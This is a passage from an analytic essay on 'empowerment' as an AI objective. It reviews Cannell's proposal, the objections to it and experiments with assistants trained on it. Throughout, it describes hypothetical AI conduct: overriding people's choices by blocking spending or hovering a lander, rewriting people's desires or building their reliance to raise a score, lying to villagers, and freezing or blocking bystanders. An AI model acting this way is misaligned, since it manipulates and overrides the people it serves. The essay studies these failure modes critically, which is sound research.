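
A commenter on Cannell's essay cited the hovering copilot as evidence that maximising empowerment isn't safe. People sometimes want to commit themselves to a decision and accept the consequences, even if this leaves them with less power. The commenter's examples were tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree.

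Cannell accepts that an AI maximising only a person's empowerment would always favour saving $100 over spending it on a good meal. But he argues that when people seem to use up power, they are often converting it into another kind. An evening out with friends turns financial power into social power, and a submarine trip provides knowledge and a good story to tell. He allows that some spending is only for pleasure, such as an expensive meal eaten alone at home.

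People often convert some options into others, as when they pay for a university course, but this doesn't explain well why most tourists want to see the ocean floor. An AI that valued the trip only for the story the tourist could tell afterwards would recommend a cheaper trip that made as good a story. It would also place no value on a last trip for someone who would die before telling anyone about it.

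The pressure to hoard may be weak, however, because empowerment is logarithmic. If a person can bring about as many outcomes as they have coins, 1,024 coins give them 10 bits of empowerment. On each later day, they would have 0.0014 bits less if they had spent one coin, and 1 bit less if they had spent half their coins. An AI that gave a modest weight to enjoyment would allow most purchases. A pure maximiser would still oppose any purchase that reduced the person's options overall, however slightly, because its objective includes nothing else.

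The protester tied to the tree is a harder case for Cannell, because she wants to lose options. Loggers can ignore a protester who will walk away when the saws start, so her protest works because she can't leave. An AI that slipped her a knife to cut the rope would restore her options but weaken her protest. If it looked far enough ahead and understood the loggers, it might infer that staying tied gives her some control over whether the tree survives. But the formula would count the tree's survival as one outcome among many, with no extra weight for being the one she cares about.

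### A wish to die

JenniferRM, another commenter, asked how an empowering AI would treat a person who, after 500 years of climbing mountains and proving theorems, decided to end their life. Death permanently reduces empowerment to zero, so Cannell answered that an AI maximising only this person's empowerment would never want them to give up. He added that the person might by then be so powerful that the AI's wishes no longer mattered. JenniferRM replied that it would already be a failure if a person had to overpower the AI, or negotiate with it, over something they might validly want.

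Cannell later argued that preventing suicide is the right result. He thinks an ideal AI that acted on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer would prevent it too. He imagines Bob, a happy man who becomes suicidal because a cosmic ray gives him a small brain tumour. Before the tumour, Bob would have wanted the AI to step in, and afterwards he would probably accept a cure. Cannell thinks nearly everyone who wants to die would prefer to have their suffering removed, if they believed this was possible. He also points out that most people don't want others to kill themselves.

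This is persuasive when the wish to die comes from an illness or pain that treatment could relieve, because preventing the death gives the person a chance to recover. It is much less persuasive when someone is close to death and no treatment can relieve their pain. Another commenter noted that euthanasia is legal in several countries and considered it the moral choice in some situations. Cannell granted elsewhere in the discussion that his convergence argument fails for agents who want to die.

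Even when prevention is right, empowerment gives a poor reason for it. An AI that maximised empowerment would try to keep Bob and the dying patient alive because of the outcomes they could still bring about. It would count their suffering only if it limited what they could do. If someone had permanently lost all ability to affect the world, the AI would have no reason to prevent their death, even if they badly wanted to live.

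### How far ahead should the AI look?

Cannell's main reply to the example of the hovering copilot is that Lunar Lander is too short a game. In reality a craft has limited fuel, running out of it would kill the pilot, and a pilot who landed safely could continue the mission for years. He argues that landing safely maximises empowerment if the AI looks far enough ahead.

He is right that no sensible assistant would hover until the fuel ran out, but when it lands depends on how many options the pilot would have on the ground. If the pilot had 3 bits of empowerment after landing, compared with 2 in the air, the assistant would land at once. If the pilot would have only 1 bit on the ground, it would hover until the last safe moment to land. And if another site offered 4 bits, it would fly there instead, even if the pilot had come to see the first one.

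A longer horizon also makes hoarding worse when the choice is about savings. The commenter who raised the submarine example pointed out that an AI with too short a cut-off is short-sighted, while one with too long a cut-off never lets anyone spend their money. A fixed cut-off between the two also postpones spending indefinitely, because an AI that protects what a person will be able to do a year from now will tomorrow protect what they can do a year from tomorrow. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* lets a designer shift the emphasis to near-term power by lowering the robot's discount factor, but the designer still has to choose its value.

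Cannell answers that death sets a natural limit, since people's power ends with their lives. But that limit would not make an AI let people spend their savings in old age, because being able to spend money counts as an option until the last day they could spend it. He also expects technology to make people potentially immortal, and therefore more patient. If so, an empowering AI would look even further ahead and have even more reason to save.

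The horizon has to be long enough for a person to regain options they give up temporarily. Lengthening it doesn't help with an irreversible choice, because the lost options never come back and a longer horizon counts more of the loss. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* largely avoids this difficulty because its assistant leaves the important design decisions to the programmer, who can delete whatever it has written, but few decisions outside a text editor are so easy to reverse.

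Cannell's other reply is to add a learned model of short-term enjoyment, which would allow the meal and perhaps the submarine trip. Du and colleagues' copilot already combined two objectives, landing and empowerment, and it hovered when the balance between them was wrong. Cannell considers finding the right balance an ordinary matter of choosing settings, as in other machine-learning systems. That comparison is fair, but Du and colleagues could find a good weight by counting successful landings. Nobody has a similar measure for a whole life, and a way to produce one would make the empowerment term largely unnecessary.

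*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that an AI give more priority to keeping a person's options open when it is less confident about what they want. This is better than a fixed weight, because the AI would let a pilot land once it was clear they wanted to, but would be cautious when it was only guessing. However, it would be most obstructive about unusual choices, such as joining a protest or giving away a fortune, because it would have the least evidence about those.

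### Capacity without enjoyment

An AI that succeeded in hoarding a person's options would leave them in almost the opposite condition to the usual wirehead, who has plenty of enjoyment but has lost the capacity to do much else. The person would be healthy and rich, with all their options open, but would have few of the things people want health and money for. Their empowerment would be real, unlike that of the office staff with the disconnected thermostat, and their savings might give them some peace of mind. But on a desire theory their life would go badly, because the AI would keep preventing them from doing what they most wanted to do.

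Hoarding is easier to notice than wireheading, since people who can't spend their own money will complain. It is also easier to reverse, because people could start spending the day after someone switched off the AI. But they would still have lost whatever couldn't wait, such as the chance to have children or to visit a parent who has since died.

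## Could an empowering AI change the person instead of their circumstances?

People who can't spend their own savings will complain, but only while they want to spend them. An AI could therefore end the complaints by changing what people want. The altered-person test checks whether a score rose because the person changed rather than because their circumstances improved.

### Wanting what one can get

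People often change in this way without an AI's help. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called the result an adaptive preference, a want that has shrunk to fit what is available. He distinguished it from a deliberate effort to change one's own character, because the fox doesn't notice that his preference is changing.

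The economist Amartya Sen saw this as a problem for anyone who measures welfare by satisfaction. People who have been poor for a long time often limit their wishes to what seems possible, so a survey of their satisfaction makes their lives look better than they are. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described a woman in southern India who had carried bricks at a kiln for decades. Only men could move up to better-paid work there, and she accepted this as the way things were.

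Suppose the person in the hallway wants to use the study and the music room, and both are locked. An AI that maximises satisfied desires can either unlock the doors or persuade the person that they never much liked those rooms, and it gets the maximum score either way. An AI that maximises empowerment gains only by unlocking the doors, which raises the score from 1.58 bits to 2. Persuasion leaves the score at 1.58 because the formula doesn't include the person's goals.

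An AI that maximises people's empowerment gains nothing by changing what they want, which is a real advantage over one that maximises their satisfaction. A month of electrical stimulation that left someone wanting only more stimulation would add nothing to their empowerment. But the AI also incurs no penalty if it changes people's wants for some other reason, and the advantage holds only if it scores their power at a single moment.

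### A person made hungry for power

Byrnes gave an example in his comments on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. An AI could spend Monday gathering resources and give them to someone on Tuesday, to use for the rest of their life. Or it could spend Monday brainwashing the person into being hungrier for power, so that they gather more resources themselves from Tuesday onwards. Byrnes couldn't see how the empowerment formula would give the first plan a higher score than the second.

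If the AI cares only about the person's empowerment on Tuesday morning, it favours giving them money over brainwashing them to be more ambitious. Empowerment is a maximum over all patterns of action, including those that only a very ambitious person would follow. The person could already have worked that hard, so brainwashing adds nothing, whereas money lets them do things they couldn't do before.

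An AI that looks after someone for years would more plausibly maximise a total, the sum of βᵗ*E*(*s*ₜ) over the states the person passes through. Each term still doesn't depend on the person's motivation, but the states themselves depend on what the person does. Someone who works every weekend and spends nothing will pass through richer states than someone who doesn't. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare scores at one fixed state, but they note that adding up scores over the states a robot's plan visits can change the plan's score.

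The simplified lunar lander shows how strong the incentive to change the person can be. Suppose β is again 0.99, and the player has 2 bits of empowerment at each step until they land, which they choose to do with a probability of 1 in 100 per step. An assistant that allows landing collects about 100 bits in total. One that forbids it collects 158, even though it removes one of the player's four outcomes. One that persuades the player never to want to land collects 200, because all four outcomes stay open and the player never picks the one that ends the game. The assistant therefore does better by changing the player than by obstructing them, and the changed player has no reason to object.

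Cannell replied to Byrnes that an AI more capable than any human could create wealth for people directly, which would work better than brainwashing them into creating it. This answers Byrnes's case well, since one person's extra effort would add little to what such an AI could earn. The answer is weaker when the problem is spending, because however much the AI gives someone, that person's wealth will be higher if they don't spend it.

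Steiner had made this point, saying the AI would have a strong incentive to persuade or rewrite him to want power as an end in itself. Cannell granted that this was probably true of people likely to lose much of their wealth through gambling or bad investments. But the formula doesn't distinguish a bad bet from a large gift to charity or a year spent looking after a parent. If all three leave the person with equally few options, the AI has the same reason to remove the desire for each.

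Cannell also expects some persuasion from the start, because using clever words to steer people towards greater empowerment looks to him like an easy gain for an AI. He thinks the AI would eventually try to change some aspects of our minds, once those became the main limit on our power. Such changes would probably be in our long-term interest, he argues, because power serves nearly any long-term goal. This reasoning supports changes that help people get what they already want, such as a better memory, but not removing a want that more power would not serve.

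One of Cannell's proposed fixes to the formula would create another incentive to change the person. He suggested counting only the outcomes a person is likely or able to reach, so that a stranger's cryptocurrency wouldn't add to their score. Consider a nurse who would never falsify a patient's records. Ordinary empowerment already counts the outcomes of falsifying them, because she is physically able to do it. If the AI counted only what she was likely to do, her honesty would lower her score, and the AI could raise the score by making her less honest.

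### Why random behaviour scores well

Effective empowerment depends on how people actually behave, so it rewards an AI for changing that behaviour, even at a single moment. Someone who wants to be in the kitchen and always goes there has complete control over where they go, but scores zero because their behaviour never varies.

The table shows what happens if the same person, with four working doors and the same wish, becomes less consistent.

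| Goes to the kitchen | Goes to each other room | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | never | 0 bits |
| 70% | 10% | 1.36 bits |
| 25% | 25% | 2 bits |

The score is highest when the person gets what they want only a quarter of the time. An assistant that maximised the score would have a reason to make them indecisive, for instance by interrupting them or praising a different room each time. An assistant that talks to people all day has many more ways to do this than one that can only move blocks around.

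Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that when the observer doesn't know the person's goal, the information splits into two parts. One is what the outcome reveals about the goal, and the other comes from randomness in how the person pursues it. They conclude that pursuing a goal and maximising this kind of information are opposites, because maximising the information needs randomness that pursuing a goal avoids. Counting only the first part would remove the reward for indecision, but that measure, goal revelation, doesn't fall when someone swaps the wires on the drinks machine.

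### An AI that does what people ask

An AI could also erode people's control while doing exactly what they intend. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that this is the likely result of aligning an AI only with its users' intentions. They object that most proposals treat those intentions as fixed, when the AI's recommendations help to form them. Even without any desire for power, a system rewarded for fulfilling people's preferences can make its task easier by simplifying those preferences.

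They add that people might not notice, because feeling in control is a poor guide to being in control, and we have not evolved a mechanism that reliably protects our actual control. They conclude that AI systems will increasingly have to judge how their actions affect people's future agency, and that this should be a separate goal from satisfying people's intentions.

Their evidence includes simulations of learning agents that receive recommendations from a truthful, non-coercive AI. Even then, small random biases could grow and narrow the agents' choices. When the AI could affect the agents' values, it changed those values drastically, even though its influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than other influences. Simple arithmetic suggests how a weak but consistent influence can do this. Suppose other influences push someone's opinion one unit up or down at random each day, while an AI always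 pushes it up by a twentieth of a unit. After 400 days, the random pushes have typically moved the opinion by about 20 units, and the AI has also moved it by 20. After 10,000 days, the random pushes have typically moved it by about 100 units and the AI by 500.

The simulations show that people could lose agency in this way, not that they are losing it. Real people can also stop using a product, and they have friends who notice when they change. Advocates of intent alignment could reply that people intend to stay in charge of their own lives, so an AI that understood their intentions would leave them in charge. Mitelut and colleagues answer that people's intentions can't protect their agency if the AI can change those intentions.

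They also suggest, less convincingly, that an AI may be said to have pre-empted a person's agency once it can predict that person's choices with a certain accuracy, such as more than 30 per cent. This has the same fault as effective empowerment, because a novelist who sits down at the same desk every morning is easy to predict even though she is doing what she wants.

### Growing reliance on advice

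*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models a narrower change, in which people keep their goals but come to follow an AI's advice more often. For example, someone starts by asking an assistant for driving directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the route alone.

Let ε be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round, the advisor can give the most helpful answer or send a slightly less useful message that builds reliance. Its reward is the person's approval, which rises with ε because people who rely on an advisor question it less. In Oberman's worked example, a message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 in the current round. If the person started with no reliance, the message also raises ε by 0.01, which adds 0.01 to approval in every later round.

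With β at 0.95, the advisor gains back 0.097 from the first such message over a session of 15 rounds, which is less than it loses by sending it. Over 16 rounds it gains back 0.102, which is more than it loses. Its best strategy is therefore to build no reliance in 15-round sessions and some in 16-round sessions. If the relationship never ended and reliance never faded, the advisor would keep building reliance until the person followed its advice about 47 per cent of the time, or 90 per cent with β at 0.99.

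This advisor maximises approval. Whether one that maximised empowerment would also encourage reliance depends on how its designer classified following advice. Suppose the person in the hallway follows the advice 40 per cent of the time, and the advice names one of the four rooms at random. They end up in the room they would have chosen 70 per cent of the time and in each of the others 10 per cent of the time. If following the advice counts as a loss of control, it has the same effect as unreliable doors, and the person has 0.64 bits of empowerment instead of 2, so the advisor has a reason to keep reliance low. If following it counts as a choice, the person still has 2 bits, and the advisor has no such reason. The same question arose about the person who could get up from the electrode but never did.

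Oberman defines a person's power as what they can still guarantee whatever the advisor says, so reliance on the advisor counts as a loss. Under this definition, a fixed cap on ε limits how much power the person can lose. Frequent resets wipe the memory that the relationship depends on, which removes the incentive to build reliance. Neither measure undoes the effects of advice already taken or restores skills that have faded from disuse.

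These results are about a model, and Oberman calls its equation for reliance a caricature. For evidence about real users, Oberman cites a 2026 analysis of conversations by Sharma and colleagues, which found measurable deference. Deferring means following advice, which is often sensible. To show that people are losing agency, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and find that the advisor's messages had increased their reliance, or that they had become worse at deciding without the advisor.

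### Which changes preserve the person?

An objective can't forbid all changes to people, because that would rule out learning to read. Cannell answers that the AI has to preserve a person's identity in order to calculate their empowerment. To estimate someone's empowerment in ten years, the AI must first find that person in the future it predicts, and if nobody there counts as them, they have no empowerment to measure.

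Steiner replied that the AI would treat this as a constraint and change everything that the constraint left free. He compared people's values to rivers that all run into the same ocean, where the water keeps no trace of its source. Cannell answered that the AI has no incentive to alter anyone's long-term goals, though it might have an incentive to change their discount rate to match its own. That exception is large, because how much a person cares about this year compared with the distant future affects whether they take the submarine trip, when they retire and how much they give away. Giving two people the same discount rate would already make their lives more alike.

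The result also depends on which earlier self the AI compares the person with. If they must stay 99 per cent similar to who they were a month earlier, they could be only 30 per cent similar to their original self after ten years without breaking the rule. Comparing them with the original prevents this drift, but it holds someone of sixty to the values they had at twenty. Oberman measures loss by the person's initial utility, so an advisor gets no credit for changing what people want. The advisor would also get no credit for helping someone enjoy a kind of music they had discovered since.

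Mitelut and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to hard-code a limit on how far an AI can affect people's values. Nobody then has to decide which values are better, but the limit would restrict an AI that teaches well as much as one that manipulates. Openness to influence is also part of being an agent. In a talk described in Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (2026), David Abel presented a proof that plasticity, the extent to which an agent's experience shapes it, is the exact mirror of empowerment, and that no agent can maximise both. Most people are far from either maximum, so they can usually gain some control without becoming harder to teach. But an AI that pushed their empowerment as high as possible would at some point have to make them less shaped by experience.

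A designer could instead penalise particular changes in people. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* describes a robot whose objective adds up people's power over future states, and whose past actions can affect how people behave. According to the paper, this robot might give people false beliefs about one another when true beliefs would leave them less able to achieve their goals. For instance, in a fishing village where everyone overfishes because they expect the others to, the robot might tell each family that the rest had agreed to stop. The paper suggests a penalty for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the robot predicts. This would discourage the lie, but it wouldn't cover other kinds of belief or changes to what people want.

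The AI could also calculate its total using a prediction of what the person would have done without its influence. It would then gain nothing by talking the lander's player out of landing, because the calculation would still use a 1 in 100 chance of landing. This removes the credit for manipulation, but also for teaching, and the AI could still change people by accident. After years of daily contact, it would be hard to say what the person would have been like without the AI.

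Elster's contrast between the fox and someone who sets out to change their own character suggests requiring the person's approval both before and after a change. Approval afterwards is not enough, since a month of stimulation can produce it. Requiring approval beforehand as well would allow most therapy and teaching, but would rule out brainwashing someone to crave power. A persuasive AI could still obtain both approvals, so the first would have to come before the AI began arguing for the change. That may be impossible if the person talks to the AI every day.

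## What have assistants trained to empower people done?

Researchers have trained assistants to clear obstacles, cook and write code, using approximations of human empowerment as the objective. The assistants mostly helped the people they were meant to help, though they sometimes left someone nearby worse off. But most of the tasks were short, used simulated people and offered little to control that wasn't useful, so the assistants had few chances to fail the way a wirehead does.

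### Clearing blocks and cooking

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues rewarded an assistant for how much better a network could predict the future when given the person's action. They first tested this in the block-moving grid from *AvE*. With two blocks, the assistant did about as well as one using the older scatter proxy, although it learned more slowly. With more blocks, it did much better than the scatter-proxy assistant, which did worse than one that moved blocks at random.

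The second task was Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained by imitation played the human cook. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Learned empowerment | Inferred reward | Scatter proxy | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

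The new assistant beat random actions by 21 to 40 per cent. Random actions are a low standard, but the other two methods mostly failed to reach it. The comparison includes no assistant that already knew what the cook wanted, so it doesn't show how much help was possible.

In one kitchen, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues explain that the assistant was increasing the effect of the cook's own actions. A customer waiting for soup might have preferred that the assistant add its onion to the second pot.

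The game's score is separate from the empowerment estimate, so these tests could have exposed an assistant that raised the estimate without raising the score, either because the estimate was wrong or because the empowerment was useless. But nearly everything a cook can change in Overcooked is related to making food, and the simulated cook had no wishes for the assistant to alter. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might exploit the estimate.

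### What the theorem assumes

Myers and colleagues also prove what they believe is the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising a person's reward. Let *J* be the person's expected reward, averaged over everything they might want and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let *E* be their effective empowerment added up over time, and let *b* measure how reliably they choose better actions over worse ones. For a long enough horizon,

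*J* ≥ (e/*b*) × √*E*,

where e is about 2.718 and *E* is in natural units of 1.44 bits each.

The theorem guarantees only a minimum reward, so a person's actual reward can fall while that minimum rises. With *b* at 2, increasing *E* from 0.04 to 0.09 raises the minimum from 0.27 to 0.41, but the person's reward could still drop from 0.8 to 0.5.

The proof's assumptions also exclude most of the failures that matter here. One assumption is that every pattern of rewards over the possible states of the world is equally likely. Someone in the hallway would then be as likely to care about the arrangement of the seven switches as about which room they were in, so every kind of control would be useful to someone. Another assumption is that the person can eventually reach any state. This is used in the proof to show that the distant future doesn't depend on where the person is now, which can't be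 true if they have permanently landed a spacecraft or spent their savings.

The theorem also assumes that the person knows how the assistant behaves and chooses accordingly. Without this assumption, the theorem would fail in cases like the drinks machine with swapped wires, because its proof relies on how much a person's actions reveal about what they want. The theorem treats those wants as fixed, so it doesn't apply to an assistant that changes them.

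### A coding assistant that stops early

Coding assistants often suggest a large block of code that starts well and then does something the programmer didn't intend. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, released in October 2025, Ellis, Myers and colleagues tried to train an assistant to stop before that point.

They took 4,138 programs, which a language model had written as stand-ins for human work, and cut each at a random place. A second model then estimated the probability π(*x*) of each possible length of the text *x* that came next. The researchers trained the assistant to write the longest stretch for which

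−log₂ π(*x*) < η,

and then stop. The threshold η sets how predictable the text has to be. At 0.32, the whole stretch must have a probability of at least 80 per cent.

The connection with empowerment is loose because entropy sets only an upper limit on a person's influence, so a choice can have high entropy and little influence. Variable names, for example, are hard to predict but usually make no difference to what the program does, and the assistant will stop for them as it would for a real decision. The researchers also estimate the entropy from a single continuation, using a model's probabilities in place of the programmer's.

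The assistant also never calculates anyone's empowerment while it works. It imitates completions that the researchers selected beforehand, so it has no incentive to hoard a programmer's options or change what the programmer wants. Good results would show that stopping at unpredictable points is useful, but they would be little evidence of how a system that searched for ways to raise someone's empowerment would behave.

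In the simulated tests, a larger language model played the programmer. In each of up to 50 rounds, it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion, then added up to ten tokens (words or parts of words) of its own. With Google's Gemma-3-27B as the programmer and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, the programmer solved 17.6 per cent of 554 competition problems with the empowerment assistant, and at most 7.0 per cent with any other assistant.

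Other pairings gave smaller gains. With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer and Qwen3-8B as the assistant, the success rate was 21.8 per cent, against 19.8 per cent for an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens. That difference is about the size of the standard error. The abstract reports an average improvement of 192 per cent over a conventionally fine-tuned assistant, but in the full results the improvements over such assistants range from 31 to 191 per cent.

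Those results also show that how often a programmer accepts suggestions is a poor measure of how much an assistant helps. The Llama programmer accepted a larger share of suggestions from the untrained ten-token assistants than from the empowerment assistants, but solved fewer problems with the untrained ones.

### Eighteen programmers

Ellis and colleagues then ran a study with 18 people, each of whom worked on one of two small Python problems, such as simulating a player who walks around a grid and may fall into lava. Participants worked alone for 25 minutes, then continued on the same problem for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. The two were the empowerment assistant and the same Llama model without the extra training, which was limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

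Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more. If people had no preference, at least 14 would choose it about 1.5 per cent of the time. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance.

| Average | Empowerment assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
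| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The empowerment assistant's higher acceptance rate looks less impressive given that it made fewer suggestions. On these averages, people accepted about 17 suggestions from it and 21 from the other assistant. They also deleted fewer of the empowerment assistant's characters, but they had accepted fewer. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted about 22 per cent of the text they accepted from the empowerment assistant and 16 per cent of the text they accepted from the other.

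People may simply have liked being interrupted less. To find out whether the choice of stopping points mattered, researchers would need to test an assistant that made equally few, equally short suggestions but ended them at arbitrary points. The published results also don't show whether participants solved their problem more often or more quickly.

The threshold raises a further doubt about what people were responding to. After a pilot study, the researchers raised η from 0.32 to 4 for human users, which lowers the required probability from 80 per cent to about 6 per cent. A long completion can have a total probability this low even if each token is likely, since 20 tokens that are each 87 per cent likely have a total probability of about 6 per cent. Still, the change means the pilot participants preferred an assistant that went well beyond the near-certain completions used in the simulations.

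*AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) describes a way to study such judgments directly. Its participants saw a brain teaser and its solution while they read a student's reasoning, and they could pause at any point to send the student a message. Researchers could use a similar method to compare where an empowerment assistant stops with where programmers say they want to decide for themselves.

A 15-minute session also can't show whether an assistant changes people, for instance by making them worse at writing code without it or more willing to accept designs they would once have questioned.

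Asking people which assistant they like is also not enough to show whether it gives them more control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might distort users' picture of reality, or lead them to judge or act against their own values. Users gave higher approval ratings to the interactions with more potential for these effects. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, and the study measured the potential for harm, not harm that had occurred. Still, its finding about ratings is a reason not to treat the preference of 14 programmers as evidence that they had more control.

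### Helping one person at another's expense

All these assistants worked with one person at a time. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, added a bystander whose empowerment the assistant ignored. For the paper's first version, posted in November 2025, they designed a few grids and trained assistants on four objectives, including the scatter proxy and the two measures of choice that Franzmeyer and colleagues had used. In one grid, all four objectives led the assistant to help the user by pushing a box into a hallway that the bystander needed. The two people weren't competing, since both could stand on the goal at once.

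Yang and colleagues have since revised the paper and retitled it *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. For the revised version, they generated 400 random layouts on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each set of abilities the assistant might have. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened.

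| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's own goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box or freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The full range is therefore 27 to 96 per cent, but 27 to 56 per cent for assistants that maximised empowerment. The difference between the objectives could be due to chance in the first two rows, but in the last two, maximising the user's empowerment was clearly better for the bystander than pursuing the user's goal.

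Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to stop them. An assistant maximising empowerment has less reason to do this, because its calculation already assumes that the bystander will move at random. The 27 per cent figure may also be lower because the comparison is with an assistant that acts at random, which will sometimes freeze the bystander too.

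An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them harmed the bystander by standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, where the bystander started trapped in a corner, the assistant could have moved the box but left it there because the user never needed to go to that corner.

The revised paper includes a theorem about when such harm occurs. Suppose the assistant chooses harmful actions more often than a random one would, by a total of *h* over time, and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least *d*. If the bystander's gains from everything else come to at most *g*, their total loss is at least *hd* − *g*. The theorem mostly adds up harm rather than predicting it, because *h* depends on what the assistant learns.

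These percentages don't estimate how often a household robot would get in someone's way, because every layout starts with boxes hemming in the user and both people follow fixed route-planning programs. A real bystander would object or move the box. The experiment was also unlikely to show an assistant maximizing empowerment in a way that was worthless to the user. Its measure of empowerment counts only the cell where a person ends up after three steps, so the assistant could not raise it by offering a panel of switches or filling a screen. The user gained mobility, which is usually useful to people who need to reach a goal.

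To remedy this, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. They tested it on 110 other layouts, in which each person had to collect a key before going to the goal. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Maximising the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest.

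Across the 106 layouts, this raised the bystander's reward but significantly lowered the user's. Whether that is a fault depends on how much the assistant owes each of them. Yang and colleagues weighted the two equally, but say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. Adding up empowerment would also be harder in a hospital than on a grid, because a robot assisting a nurse would have to know what every patient and visitor nearby could do.

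## Is a larger set of options better for the person who has it?

Experiments on grids and in text editors can show whether an assistant gave someone more options, but not whether having more options makes that person's life better. Economists and philosophers have debated the second question for decades, mostly without AI in mind. They compare option sets, each made up of the outcomes a person could bring about from their current situation. The simplest method is to count the outcomes in each set.

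### Three axioms that lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank option sets by how much freedom they offer. They proposed three axioms:

- Any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom, since neither leaves the person a choice.
- A set of two different options offers more freedom than either option alone.
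- Adding the same new option to two sets never changes how they compare.

They also assumed that the ranking is transitive, so that if one set offers at least as much freedom as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, the first offers at least as much as the third.

Each axiom looks harmless, but together they allow only one ranking. Suppose one person can enter the kitchen or the study, and another can enter the music room or the bedroom. By the first axiom, the kitchen alone offers as much freedom as the music room alone. By the third, adding the study to both keeps them equal, so "kitchen or study" equals "music room or study". The first axiom also makes the study alone equal to the bedroom alone, and adding the music room to both makes "music room or study" equal to "music room or bedroom". The two people therefore have equal freedom, whatever the rooms contain.

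The same kind of swap works in sets of any size, so all sets with the same number of options rank equally. The second axiom ranks "kitchen or study" above the kitchen alone. Adding the music room to both shows that a set of three ranks above a set of two, and adding further rooms extends this to larger sets. Ranking by size is therefore the only ranking that satisfies the axioms, and Pattanaik and Xu themselves call it "naive".

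In a deterministic world, empowerment ranks sets of options the same way as counting does, because it rises with the number of distinguishable outcomes. The objections to counting apply to empowerment too. They are more serious for empowerment because Pattanaik and Xu were ranking freedom, while an AI that maximises empowerment for people's benefit uses the ranking as a guide to their welfare.

### Dreadful options and near-duplicates

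Amartya Sen objected that counting options makes a choice among three dreadful ones worth as much as a choice among three excellent ones. A patient who must pick one of three agonising treatments has 1.58 bits of empowerment, the same as a patient who can pick one of three painless ones. A patient who can have only the best of the painless treatments has zero.

The first axiom already commits us to part of this. Gustafsson (2019) defends a similar condition in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*. He allows that it may be better overall to have a good outcome forced on you than a bad one, but says the difference can't lie in freedom of choice, because neither situation offers any. That is reasonable for freedom, but the same claim about welfare would be absurd, since it would make a forced cure no better than a forced illness.

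Near-duplicate options cause trouble even for a measure of freedom. By the first axiom, someone who can get to work only by train has as much freedom as someone who can get there only in a red car. By the third, adding a blue car to both leaves them equal, although most people would say that a train and a car give more real choice than two cars of different colours. The third axiom is at fault, because how much freedom an option adds depends on which options the person already has.

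Some economists have tried to measure variety instead. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, proposed comparing the range that each set of options covers. By this measure, if jobs differed only in pay, a £30,000 job would add nothing to a choice between a £20,000 job and a £40,000 job. This excludes duplicates, but it also ignores options in the middle, even though one of them may be what someone wants. Empowerment excludes some duplicates by counting outcomes as one if the chosen description of the world doesn't distinguish them. If the description leaves out colour, the two cars count as one, but whoever writes the description must first decide that colour doesn't matter.

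Sen's example of an option that adds nothing of value is a second car much like the first but with a defective gearbox. Pattanaik and Xu proposed in 1998, according to Gustafsson, that an option adds no freedom if every reasonable person would rank it below something already available. Under this rule the second car adds no freedom, but the rule requires a list of reasonable preferences, which counting outcomes was supposed to make unnecessary.

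Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, shows what counting options assumes about preferences. If we know exactly what someone wants, we can value a set by its best option. If they might have any of several preferences, we can say that one set is at least as good as another when its best option is at least as good under every one of those preferences. The economist Kenneth Arrow assigned a probability to each possible preference and averaged the value of the set's best option across them. When every possible ordering of the options is equally likely, his method can rank sets the same way counting does.

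Counting options therefore makes sense for someone who knows nothing about what people want, but we know at least that hardly anyone would choose the car with the broken gearbox.

### What an option can be good for

The least controversial reason to want options is that they are a means to something else. A person with more jobs to choose from is more likely to find one that suits them. Foster notes that this assumes the extra options have some value and that choosing among them isn't too burdensome.

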